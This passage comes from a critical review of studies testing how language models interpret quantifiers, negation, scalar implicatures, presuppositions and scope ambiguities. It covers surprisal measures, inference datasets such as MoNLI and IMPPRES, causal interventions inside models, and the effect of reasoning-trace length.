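| Few postmen carry | 11.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The small model passes the "few" item on Michaelov and Bergen's measure because it assigns "oil" a lower surprisal than "mail". It passes by accident, since "few" has no effect on its predictions. The large model fails because it still assigns "mail" a much higher probability, although "few" reduces the difference in surprisal between the words from 9 bits to 5.

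Gupta instead compares each word's surprisal after different quantifiers. "Mail" should have a higher surprisal after "few" than after "most", and "oil" should have a lower one. The large model passes both comparisons (7.0 against 5.5 for "mail", and 12.0 against 13.5 for "oil"), and the small model passes neither. This method also controls for differences in the two words' frequency and token count.

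The real models seem to behave somewhat like these imaginary ones. When Gupta repeated the original test without quantifiers, the scores changed with model size in almost the same way. The original measure therefore mostly reflects how strongly a model associates postmen with mail, as Michaelov's explanation also implies.

Gupta also objects that what is typical for people may not be typical for the model, since for every phrase the typical word was missing from the 100 most probable continuations in one version of GPT-2. This objection is less convincing, because a model can show knowledge that postmen carry mail rather than oil even if it gives some other word a higher probability than either.

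Larger models did better on the comparison between "most" and "few", but the best score, from the largest GPT-3, was only about 61%. If that model had guessed wherever the quantifier made no difference, the quantifier would have determined the answer in only about 22% of the comparisons (0.22 + 0.78 / 2 = 0.61).

Gupta also compared each quantifier with the bare phrase "postmen carry". Larger models did better on "few" but worse on "most", which Gupta calls inverse scaling. This conclusion is doubtful because "Postmen carry mail" is already a generalization about postmen. Adding "most" gives a reader no reason to expect "mail" more strongly, and may suggest that some postmen are exceptions. The large model in the table fails this test for "most" with both words, but its predictions are sensible.

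The tests of "few" have a related problem. "Few postmen carry oil" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, because nobody expects postmen to carry oil. Someone who writes "few postmen carry" is more likely correcting an expectation, perhaps that postmen carry weapons or cash. A model could understand "few" perfectly and still leave the probability of "oil" unchanged, as Urbach and Kutas's readers seem to have done.

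Neither study therefore gives good evidence that larger models understand "few" less well. Larger models have stronger associations between words, and their predictions also respond to the quantifier somewhat more often, but the response is usually too weak to outweigh the association. These models all date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are limited evidence about current ones.

### Filling a blank after "all", "some" and "no"

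In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) had BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) fill blanks in 238 pairs of sentences, such as "All insects have ___" and "No insect has ___". The same word can't make both of these sentences true, so the predictions should differ. But BERT and ALBERT had the same first choice for both sentences in 27% of the pairs, and RoBERTa did in 25%.

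The three models did better here than on the equivalent pairs with and without negation, where a model's first choice was the same for both sentences 38% to 46% of the time. But the grammar of the quantifier sentences may have helped, since "all insects have" is plural and "no insect has" is singular. ALBERT also tended to predict similar words for all the sentences with a given quantifier, whatever the subject, so low overlap isn't good evidence that a model has combined the quantifier with the rest of the sentence.

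Some of the overlap isn't clearly a mistake either. The test also includes pairs with "all" and "some", which Kalouli and colleagues treat as incompatible because "some" often suggests "not all". By the set definitions, "All cars have wheels" and "Some cars have wheels" are both true, so a model that predicts "wheels" in both is wrong only if "some" has to mean "some but not all".

When BERT filled the blank about insects with body parts, the vectors for those words had little similarity to the quantifier's vector. The similarity was higher for words less related to insects, such as "nothing" and "died". Kalouli and colleagues conclude that models neglect quantifiers when a strong association is available. This agrees with Michaelov's explanation for "squirrels" and "nuts", though similarity between vectors doesn't show what caused a prediction.

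### From "Few animals ran" to "Few dogs ran"

A model may understand a quantifier better than its next-word predictions suggest, just as people showed a better understanding when they rated whole sentences. Tests of inference measure that understanding more directly. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

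When the two sentences differ in one word, monotonicity gives the right answer. "Some dogs ran" entails "Some animals ran", and "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran". "Few" is harder because it has two readings. "Few animals ran" entails "Few dogs ran" if "few" means a small number, but not if it means a small share. To test the restrictor of "few", a designer therefore has to choose a reading, and a model that follows the other will seem to make a mistake. Items about the nuclear scope avoid this problem, since "Few dogs moved" entails "Few dogs ran" on both readings.

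*Can Neural Networks Understand Monotonicity Reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced MED, a test set for inferences of this kind. The best inference models of the time scored under 55% and did especially badly on downward inferences. Results from training on additional monotonicity examples suggested that what a model learned about one direction might not carry over to the other.

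The cause is easier to see in a simpler test, where "not" is the only downward-entailing expression. For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) took sentences from SNLI, a large collection of inference examples, and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. The resulting dataset, MoNLI, has 1,476 examples without "not" and 1,202 in which the noun is in the scope of "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the other way round. Without "not", the direction of entailment is reversed.

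The first of the four models tested adds up word vectors and ignores word order. The second is an LSTM that reads in both directions. The third, ESIM, uses LSTMs and aligns the words of the two sentences, and the fourth is BERT. All four learned the inference task from SNLI. The last column gives their accuracy after further training on examples with "not". Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", after further training |
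|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% |
| LSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

In positive sentences, BERT's predictions correctly reflected that flowers are plants. It scored only 2.2% on sentences with "not" because it made the same predictions as it did without the word, and these were wrong almost every time. The weaker models did better with "not" largely because they were less reliable at relating flowers to plants.

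SNLI had given the models little training on "not", since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, a second collection with about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results. But Geiger and colleagues suspect that few of those examples depend on one noun being more general than another.

The replaced nouns in the test did not appear in the further training, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing an answer for each pair of nouns. For example, a model might be trained on sentences about people, food and instruments, and then be tested on sentences about dogs and buildings. Only BERT learned the new task while keeping nearly all of its accuracy on SNLI, which went from 90.8% to 90.5%.

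This is good evidence that BERT could apply a reversal to new words, but weaker evidence that "not" triggered the reversal. All the further training examples contain "not", so a model could succeed by reversing its answer whenever the two sentences differ in one noun. Such a model would fail on the examples without "not", but the main results don't include scores on those examples after the further training. SNLI wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because most of its sentence pairs differ in more than one noun.

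### Does BERT carry out the reversal step by step?

A model can solve MoNLI by finding which of the two nouns is more general, checking whether the sentence contains "not", and reversing the answer if it does. Geiger and colleagues looked for these three steps in the BERT model that had received further training.

Probes detected the relation between the nouns at nearly every location tested, but this doesn't show that BERT uses it. The researchers therefore also patched the network. At the third of BERT's twelve layers, they swapped the vector for the replaced noun in the hypothesis with the corresponding vector from another example. If this vector carries the relation between the nouns, BERT's answer should change when the relations in the two examples differ and stay the same otherwise.

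They made about 7 million such swaps, one for every pair of examples, then searched for groups in which every swap had the predicted result. The largest group has 98 examples, and three others have between 37 and 63. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

For the group of 98 examples, more than 9,000 swaps all had to give the right result, which is a demanding standard. But the group is less than 4% of the total and contains only 13 of the 69 specific nouns. BERT may follow the three steps for some families of nouns and do something else for the rest. It may also store the relation in different places for different sentences, which patching one position wouldn't reveal.

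Jumelet and colleagues' probe for monotonicity showed that an LSTM groups together the contexts that license NPIs, but BERT's 2.2% shows why such grouping isn't enough for inference. A network could learn that "ever" can appear after "not" without using "not" to determine what a sentence entails.

### Combining two polarities in newer models

Some recent general-purpose models handle simple negation without any special training. Doan and colleagues tested seven of them on statements about invented places and objects. The models received one or three statements and a claim, and chose between "must be true", "must be false" and "cannot be determined". For each combination of a statement and a claim, the proposed calculation is

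answer = m × p_s × p_c

Here m is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event, and 0 if they don't. The polarities p_s and p_c are 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of 1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means the answer can't be determined.

If the statement is "John did not visit PlaceA", the result for the claim "John visited PlaceA" is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. For the claim "John did not visit PlaceA", the result is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1, so it is true. For a claim about PlaceB, m is 0, so the result is 0 whatever the polarities.

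The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tests. The statement and claim describe the same event in the first test and different events in the second. In the third, the model has to find the relevant statement among three.

| Model | Same event | Different events | Three statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
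| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

The last two models answered "true" to nearly everything, so they scored about 50% on the first and third tests and zero on the second. The single-letter answer format, rather than negation, may have caused these failures. OLMo and Granite could compare polarities but often gave a definite answer when the events were different.

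Correct answers don't show that a model performs this calculation, so Doan and colleagues also intervened in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They had found one part of the internal state that carries whether the events match and another that carries whether the polarities agree. To see whether the two work together, they started from a prompt in which nothing matched the claim. They copied into it the first part from a prompt with a match, and the second part from one that had no match and whose own answer was "cannot be determined".

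Copying both parts led Qwen3-8B to give the intended answer in 98.5% of cases when that answer was "true" and 92.3% when it was "false". Copying only one part did so in less than 3% of cases. Phi-4 Mini gave the intended answer in 92.3% of "true" cases and 62.8% of "false" cases when both parts were copied, and in at most 12.5% of cases when only one was.

However, the second part of the state doesn't have a fixed meaning. When Doan and colleagues copied it from a prompt without a match into a prompt with one, the answer should have stayed the same if the polarities agreed in both prompts or disagreed in both, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. Perhaps the model doesn't compare the polarities of unrelated events, since it doesn't need to. When the events do match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is "true", so the experiments can't distinguish agreement from the answer.

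The part that Doan and colleagues learned from sentences with "did not" also worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", which contains no negative word. Performance was less consistent on 620 natural examples from MNLI, arranged in groups of four that combine affirmative and negated versions of two sentences. Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% of the examples correctly, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

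The calculation doesn't work for quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but "no one" and "John" are different subjects, so m is 0 and the predicted answer is "cannot be determined". To get this right, a model has to use the fact that John is one of the people "no one" rules out, much as it has to use the fact that flowers are plants in MoNLI. A single polarity for each sentence wouldn't be enough for "every" either, because "every" reverses inferences in its restrictor and preserves them in its nuclear scope.

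### Choosing a quantifier for a picture

Inference tests assume a fixed meaning for each quantifier, but "few" and "many" have no exact cut-off. Researchers can find out which amounts a model calls "few" or "many" by showing it a scene and asking for a description. Earlier work of this kind gave mixed results. Enyan and colleagues (2024), among others, found that models have problems with quantifiers, while Wong and colleagues (2025) found that models use them much as people do.

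Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, separated the choice of quantifier from the ability to estimate quantities. People and models saw images of 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles. They completed "___ objects are squares" with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and also estimated the proportion of squares. Forty people took part in each of six languages: English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan.

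Two of the five models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other three are GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. The reasoning models estimated proportions almost as well as people. The other models' estimates rose too slowly with the number of squares and tended to be too low when more than half of the shapes were squares. If one of these three describes a picture with 80 squares as "some", it may have misjudged the number of squares rather than the meaning of the word.

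The reasoning models therefore give clearer evidence about meaning. In most languages, people used "a few" for the smallest proportions, then "some", "many" and "most" as the proportions grew. Catalan was the only language where the words for "a few" and "some" covered the same range. O4-mini generally used the same order as people but did not reproduce the Catalan exception. GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many", and in Greek it mainly used "a few" and "most".

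The clearest difference between people and models was in their use of "most". In all six languages, people used it most often when they estimated that 91% to 100% of the shapes were squares. The two reasoning models used it most often when the proportion was somewhere between 51% and 70%. "All" wasn't among the options, which may have led people to choose "most" for the highest proportions, but the models had the same four choices.

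The set definition makes "most objects are squares" true whenever the squares outnumber the circles. The reasoning models' typical uses of "most" are therefore correct, which suggests that these models apply the definition correctly. But their uses don't match people's preference for using "most" when the proportion is well above half, which the definition alone doesn't explain.

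## Implicature, presupposition and scope readings of quantifiers

Listeners often infer more from a quantifier than its set definition provides. "Some" suggests "not all", "both" presupposes that there are exactly two, and a sentence with two quantifiers can have two meanings. Researchers have tested models on all three, but a model can often get the expected answer from familiar word patterns.

### From "some" to "not all"

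Suppose Alice says "Some of the students passed". The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains in steps why a listener concludes that not all of them did:

1. Literally, the sentence means that the students and the people who passed overlap. This is true even if every student passed.
2. Alice could have said "All of the students passed", which is just as relevant and more informative.
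3. A cooperative speaker makes the most informative relevant statement that she believes, so Alice doesn't believe that all of them passed.
4. If Alice knows all the results, she must believe that not all of them passed.

If Alice has seen only half the results, step 4 fails, and the listener can conclude only that she doesn't know whether all of them passed.

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models draw this inference, using sentence pairs generated from templates, such as "Some skateboards tipped over" and "Not all skateboards tipped over". In this natural language inference task, the right label for the pair is "entailment" if the model adds the implicature and "neutral" (neither entailment nor contradiction) if it doesn't.

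| First sentence | Second sentence | Literal answer | Answer with the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

They tested BERT, the LSTM-based model InferSent, and a model that adds up word vectors, all trained for the inference task on the MNLI collection. BERT gave the answer with the implicature in 55% of cases and the literal answer in 36%. Random guessing would give each a third of the time. The other two models were unreliable even on control pairs like "all" and "none", so their results are hard to interpret. BERT did worse with other words. It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and", so it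 couldn't have drawn an implicature from the difference between them.

BERT may have drawn the inference less often than the 55% suggests. "Contradiction" is the answer with the implicature in four of the six rows, and it is also the right answer to every control pair. A model that always answered "contradiction" would pass the controls and seem to draw the implicature 67% of the time. BERT can't have done this consistently, because 33% of its answers would then have fitted neither column, and only 9% did. But a weaker tendency to answer "contradiction" could have raised its score.

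BERT probably didn't learn the inference from MNLI. Three experts examined 200 of its sentence pairs, and at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which involved "some" and "all". Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the inference from its earlier training on ordinary text, because people write for readers who draw such inferences. But that text also contains the phrase "some but not all", and BERT could have learned to associate "some" with "not all" without going through Grice's steps. The template sentences can't distinguish this association from Gricean reasoning, because they have no speaker who might or might not know all the results.

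### Expected alternatives

The inference is stronger in some sentences than in others. People readily take "I like some country music" to mean "some, but not all", but they rarely read "not all" into a remark about helping others appreciate "some of the things that we have here". Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* that the inference is stronger when the listener has more reason to expect the alternative "all".

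They used 1,363 sentences containing "some" from telephone conversations. People had rated how similar each sentence was to the same sentence with "some, but not all". They inserted "but not" and a mask after "some", then measured BERT's surprisal for "all" at the mask. People's inferences tended to be stronger when surprisal was lower (r = −0.400).

A second measure allows for the possibility that listeners have a concept in mind and not a particular word. It averages the probabilities of several alternatives a, weighted by their similarity to the strong word s:

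concept surprisal = −log [ Σₐ P(a) × sim(a, s) / Σₐ sim(a, s) ]

Take "The elephant is big, but not enormous", with invented numbers. "Enormous" has a probability of 0.01, and its similarity to itself is 1. "Huge" has a probability of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.8, and "funny" has a probability of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.2. The surprisal of "enormous" alone is 6.6 bits, but the concept surprisal is only 3.5 bits, because "huge" means much the same thing and is a likely continuation.

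For "some" and "all", concept surprisal predicted people's ratings slightly better (r = −0.432), and it still helped after Hu and colleagues controlled for other known influences, such as whether the sentence contains "some of the". They then used GPT-2 to compare 148 pairs of words, such as "big" and "enormous", in four sets of human data. Concept surprisal predicted the strength of the inference in three sets, while the surprisal of the exact word did so in only one.

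These correlations explain less than a fifth of the variation and concern only which alternatives a listener considers. The listener still has to rule those alternatives out, and a language model could supply the expectations without drawing that inference. On this account, people also rely on their experience of which words speakers contrast, so familiar patterns aren't a rival explanation here.

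Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw the inference themselves, using 60 word pairs and two model families, Flan-T5 and Qwen2. Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good", and also asked the models which of the two they could conclude. The Qwen models did very badly on the probability comparison, but several answered the direct question almost perfectly. Across models, the two measures were only weakly correlated (mostly between 0.10 and 0.25).

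Neither result is easy to interpret. People seldom state an implicature right after the sentence that suggests it, so the first method may underestimate the models. And a near-perfect score doesn't necessarily mean that a model draws inferences as people do. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues used, 100% of people inferred "not always" from "sometimes", but only 4% inferred "not hideous" from "ugly". A model that draws the inference every time gets a perfect score in Cho's test without having learned this difference.

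### Removing the sentence or cancelling the inference

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses natural examples. Someone says "Some places nail them for tax", and the model has to judge whether it is true that not all places do. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on implicatures of this kind. But in a control experiment, models could often identify the intended implicature without the context or the sentence meant to suggest it. "Not all places tax this" is plausible anyway, so a model can get the answer right from a little general information about taxes, without inferring anything from the speaker's use of "some".

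The researchers also added a remark that cancels the implicature, such as "I think they all do that now". A model passed if it gave the implicature a lower probability after the remark. This is a better test, because general knowledge about taxes stays the same while the right answer changes. It is lenient, though, since any decrease counts. Models still did worse than people, especially in natural conversations, and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did worse even when the remark explicitly denied the implicature.

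### What longer thinking does to "some"

Users can often control the length of a reasoning model's trace, the text it produces before it answers. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this to study how the same model interprets "some" with and without extra thinking. In a typical item, someone says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play.

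The table shows the effect of longer thinking, in percentage points, on the share of answers that matched the implicature. The last two columns come from a version that asked whether the implicature follows from the sentence and offered three options instead of "yes" and "no".

| Model | "Some", yes or no | "Or", yes or no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
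| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 (not significant) | −5.1 | −15.6 |

Thinking made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally, and four less literally. DeepSeek-V4, which Kou and colleagues ran as a closed model, also interpreted "some" less literally when it thought. Whether thinking made Claude more or less literal depended on the format of the question.

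The researchers cut the traces off at various points and made the model answer, to find out when the interpretation changes. Qwen3-8B drew the implicature from "some" in 35.8% of cases with no trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% after the complete trace. In about two thirds of its traces, the model gave the answer with the implicature after an early cut and the literal answer after the complete trace.

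This differs from what some experiments found in people. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" because all elephants are mammals take longer to respond than those who accept it, and people reject it less often under time pressure. People seem to interpret the sentence less literally when they think longer, although other researchers dispute these findings.

Kou and colleagues think their results fit Stephen Levinson's theory that listeners draw the implicature by default and cancel it if there is evidence against it. They suggest that the models use their reasoning to check what strictly follows. Frequent patterns in text could produce the same sequence. "Some" is associated with "not all" in conversation, but texts that reason step by step about "some" are often logic exercises, in which it means "at least one". The results for OLMo-3 fit this explanation. When it answered without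 a reasoning trace, it favoured the implicature in 75.6% of cases before any training on written-out reasoning and in 39.7% afterwards, while the figure was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. But a Qwen model trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1 went from 41.0% to 85.9%, so training on written-out reasoning doesn't always weaken the preference for the implicature.

"Some" allows both interpretations, so a literal answer isn't a mistake. The experiment shows that many reasoning models can give either one, depending on how long they reason and how the question is phrased.

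### Presuppositions of "both" and "only"

A speaker can cancel an implicature, but a presupposition is harder to remove, even by denying or questioning the sentence.

| Sentence | Taken for granted | Asserted or asked |
|---|---|---|
| Both students left. | There are exactly two students. | Each of them left. |
| It isn't true that both students left. | There are exactly two students. | At least one of them stayed. |
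| Did both students leave? | There are exactly two students. | Did each of them leave? |
| Only Ann left. | Ann left. | Nobody else left. |
| It isn't true that only Ann left. | Ann left. | Somebody else left too. |
| Did only Ann leave? | Ann left. | Did anybody else leave? |

One explanation is that a sentence is neither true nor false unless its presupposition holds. If there are five students, "Both students left" has no truth value. Negation turns true into false and false into true, but it can't give a truth value to a sentence that has none. The negated sentence therefore needs exactly two students as well, and so does the question, which asks which of the two values is right. Other theorists locate presuppositions in what speakers take for granted and not in the sentence's meaning. On that view too, someone who denies that both students left is still assuming that there are two. (The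 presupposition of "only" is also what makes it a difficult licensor for the entailment account of NPIs.)

Jeretič and colleagues tested eight kinds of expression that carry presuppositions. BERT always inferred "Lucille went to Spain" from "Only Lucille went to Spain", but it almost never inferred "Exactly two flowers bloomed" from "Both flowers that bloomed died". The researchers suspect this is partly because "exactly" may have appeared mostly in neutral examples in MNLI.

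They then put the expressions under negation, in questions, after "if" and in statements of possibility. They counted only items where the model had recognized the presupposition in the plain sentence and also knew that, for example, a question doesn't entail the corresponding statement. On these items BERT recognized the surviving presupposition at least 80% of the time. The model that adds up word vectors did so at least 90% of the time, although it ignores word order and so can't tell what is inside the scope of a negation. (It had failed most of the controls, so its figure comes from a selected minority of items.)

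Jeretič and colleagues point out that ignoring word order does little harm here, because a presupposition usually survives wherever its trigger appears in the sentence. A model that has learned to infer the rest of a sentence whenever it contains "only" has learned most of the rule. Exceptions would be more informative, but the test has none. For example, "If there are exactly two students, both students left" doesn't presuppose that there are exactly two, and a model that reacts only to "both" would get this wrong. BERT also had trouble with altered presuppositions. Like the other models, it couldn't reliably recognize that "Did Jo's cat go?" leaves open whether Amy has a cat.

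Longer thinking led to more literal readings of "some", but it helped with presuppositions. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 22.2 percentage points on items from the same collection and by 9.9 points on natural examples. Kou and colleagues see this as evidence that thinking doesn't simply make models worse at pragmatics. Checking strict consequences could also explain both results. It could stop a model from drawing implicatures and help it with presuppositions, since working out what has to be the case for a sentence to be true or false is close to a logic exercise. Even with thinking, the model was right on only about 66% of the presupposition items in a later held-out test.

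### Percentages for "few", "some" and "most"

If implicatures restrict "some" to less than all, they should also affect the percentages people associate with it. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2023) had people replace the percentages in 744 statements from Wikipedia with quantifiers. On average, "few" stood for about 7%, "some" for 23%, "most" for 69% and "all" for 89%. The annotators often disagreed about which quantifier to use (κ = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

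The researchers then tried to recover percentages from quantifiers with RoBERTa and similar models trained on inference. A literal listener L₀ asks how strongly the sentence with the quantifier q entails the sentence with the percentage p:

L₀(p | q) ∝ entailment("Some apples are red" → "30% of apples are red")

A pragmatic listener L₁ considers instead which quantifier a speaker S₀ would have chosen for each percentage, and how common that percentage is:

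S₀(q | p) ∝ entailment("30% of apples are red" → "Some apples are red")

L₁(p | q) ∝ S₀(q | p) × P(p)

In a simple example with invented numbers, a speaker uses "some" or "all" to describe one of two equally common percentages, 30% and 100%. At 30%, the entailment score is 0.9 for "some" and 0.1 for "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability 0.9. At 100%, both quantifiers score 0.9, so the probability of "some" is 0.5. A listener who hears "some" gives 30% a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and 100% a probability of 0.36. "Some" suggests the lower percentage because "all" would have fit 100% equally well, which is a graded form of Grice's argument.

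The pragmatic listener was closer than the literal listener to people's percentages with all four models. For RoBERTa, the cross-entropy (lower is better) fell from 1.69 to 1.29. For "Some kites are made of plastic", the literal listener's range was 80–100% and the pragmatic listener's was 10–50%, and 62% of people preferred the pragmatic range. But for "Most owls live in forests", 66% preferred the literal listener's 80–100% to the pragmatic listener's 60–100%.

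On the Wikipedia sentences, a score for the overlap between predicted and actual ranges rose by about a fifth, from 21.7 to 26.3 out of 100, but the single best guess was in the right range only a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that models understand quantifiers better when one treats interpretation as pragmatic reasoning. But the reasoning is in the formulas they added, and RoBERTa only supplies entailment scores. The two listeners also use entailment scores in opposite directions. "Some apples are red" doesn't entail any particular percentage, whereas "30% of apples are red" does entail that some are. Part of the improvement may simply come from scoring an entailment that can hold. Using the reversed scores without making the quantifiers compete would separate this effect from that of the pragmatic reasoning.

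The Wikipedia averages may also help explain how models described the pictures of squares and circles. In the experiment by Montero and colleagues, reasoning models used "most" mainly for 51% to 70%, unlike people. That range includes 69%, the average percentage that people described with "most" in the Wikipedia sentences. The average depends on which percentages the text contains, so it isn't strictly comparable with the models' range. Still, people could choose "all" for the Wikipedia sentences but not for the pictures, and the models may have learned to use "most" as people do when "all" is available.

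This doesn't explain the errors of the models without reasoning training. Half of GPT-4o's uses of "most" were for pictures that it estimated to be 40% to 70% squares, so it sometimes used "most" for less than half. In English, Gemma 3 didn't use "most" for larger proportions than "many". Montero and colleagues attribute such problems to learning a word's meaning from the words around it, which works less well for "many" than for words with a definite topic. They add that reasoning training rewards a single right answer and so doesn't teach a model how much speakers vary.

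### Two readings of "Every student read a book"

When a sentence has two quantifiers, its meaning can depend on which one applies last. "Every student read a book" has two readings. To get the first, combine "read" with "a book", which gives the set of individuals who read at least one book, and then say that every student belongs to this set:

∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))

For the second, begin with "every student", which gives the set of things that every student read, and then say that at least one book belongs to it:

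∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

The first is the surface reading, since "every" comes before "a" in the sentence and has scope over it. The second is the inverse reading. If three students each read a different book and nothing else, only the surface reading is true. If they all read *Emma*, both are true, because the inverse reading entails the surface one. In "A student read every book", the surface reading entails the inverse one instead.

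C-command doesn't predict this ambiguity, because the subject c-commands the object but not vice versa. A theory that bases scope on the visible tree therefore allows only the surface reading. Kiss and Pafel (2017), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, give the counterexample "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO", which is true if a different person speaks each language. English speakers generally find inverse readings harder than surface readings. Most linguists hold that Mandarin doesn't allow inverse readings in such sentences, though some experiments suggest that speakers accept them to some degree.

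World knowledge also helps people choose between scope readings. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) asked a language model how many states are involved in "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment". The model answered one, whereas most speakers would think of several. Saba concluded from a few such examples that statistical models lack the necessary background knowledge.

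A larger study soon contradicted this. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) gave models ambiguous sentences, each with two statements that spelled out the readings. In some cases, more than 90% of the models' choices matched the reading people preferred, and they take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to the ambiguity. A model might get many of these right by choosing the more plausible statement, but people also use plausibility to choose a reading, and knowledge of what is plausible is the kind Saba thought the models lacked.

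### English and Mandarin stories

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) compared models with native speakers and second-language learners of English and Mandarin. Each test sentence followed a story that fitted one of its readings. People rated the sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured its surprisal for the seven main models. The table gives the averages for the English version of Llama.

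| Sentence type | After a story in which different children climb different trees | After a story with only one tree or only one climber |
|---|---|---|
| Every child climbed a tree | 3.1 (surface) | 3.4 (inverse) |
| A child climbed every tree | 4.0 (inverse) | 4.4 (surface) |

Llama seems to prefer the surface reading of the first sentence, as people do, and the inverse reading of the second, which people find especially difficult. The other models that distinguished the readings in English showed the same pattern. But in both rows the preferred story is about several children and several trees, and the difference is about the same size. Either sentence may simply be more predictable to the models after such a story, whatever the order of the quantifiers. Repetition could also make "Every child climbed a tree" easier to predict, because its surface story contains that exact sentence near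 the end.

Fang and colleagues compare the distribution of each model's responses with that of a group of people, rather than reporting accuracies. Higher scores mean greater similarity. Most groups scored above 0.7, even for the sentences where models and people preferred opposite readings, so a high score doesn't show that a model interprets scope as people do. BERT scored lowest, yet only the BERT models consistently found inverse readings less likely in Mandarin than in English, as people did. That comparison is also unreliable, because surprisal depends on how a model divides each language into tokens. The English GPT-2 had lower surprisals for the Mandarin sentences than for the English ones, which can't be because it was better at Mandarin.

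Fang and colleagues nevertheless consider scope a good test of whether models represent meaning beyond surface statistics, because a reader has to combine the sentence with its context. Their better evidence comes from directly asking DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, for the probability of each sentence after its story. It favoured the surface reading in 96.7% of the Mandarin cases and in over 73% of the English ones, and people also favour that reading more strongly in Mandarin. A preference for one kind of story can't explain this result, because it would favour the surface reading in only half of the sentences. Repetition could still explain it if the surface stories repeat the test sentence more often than the inverse ones do.
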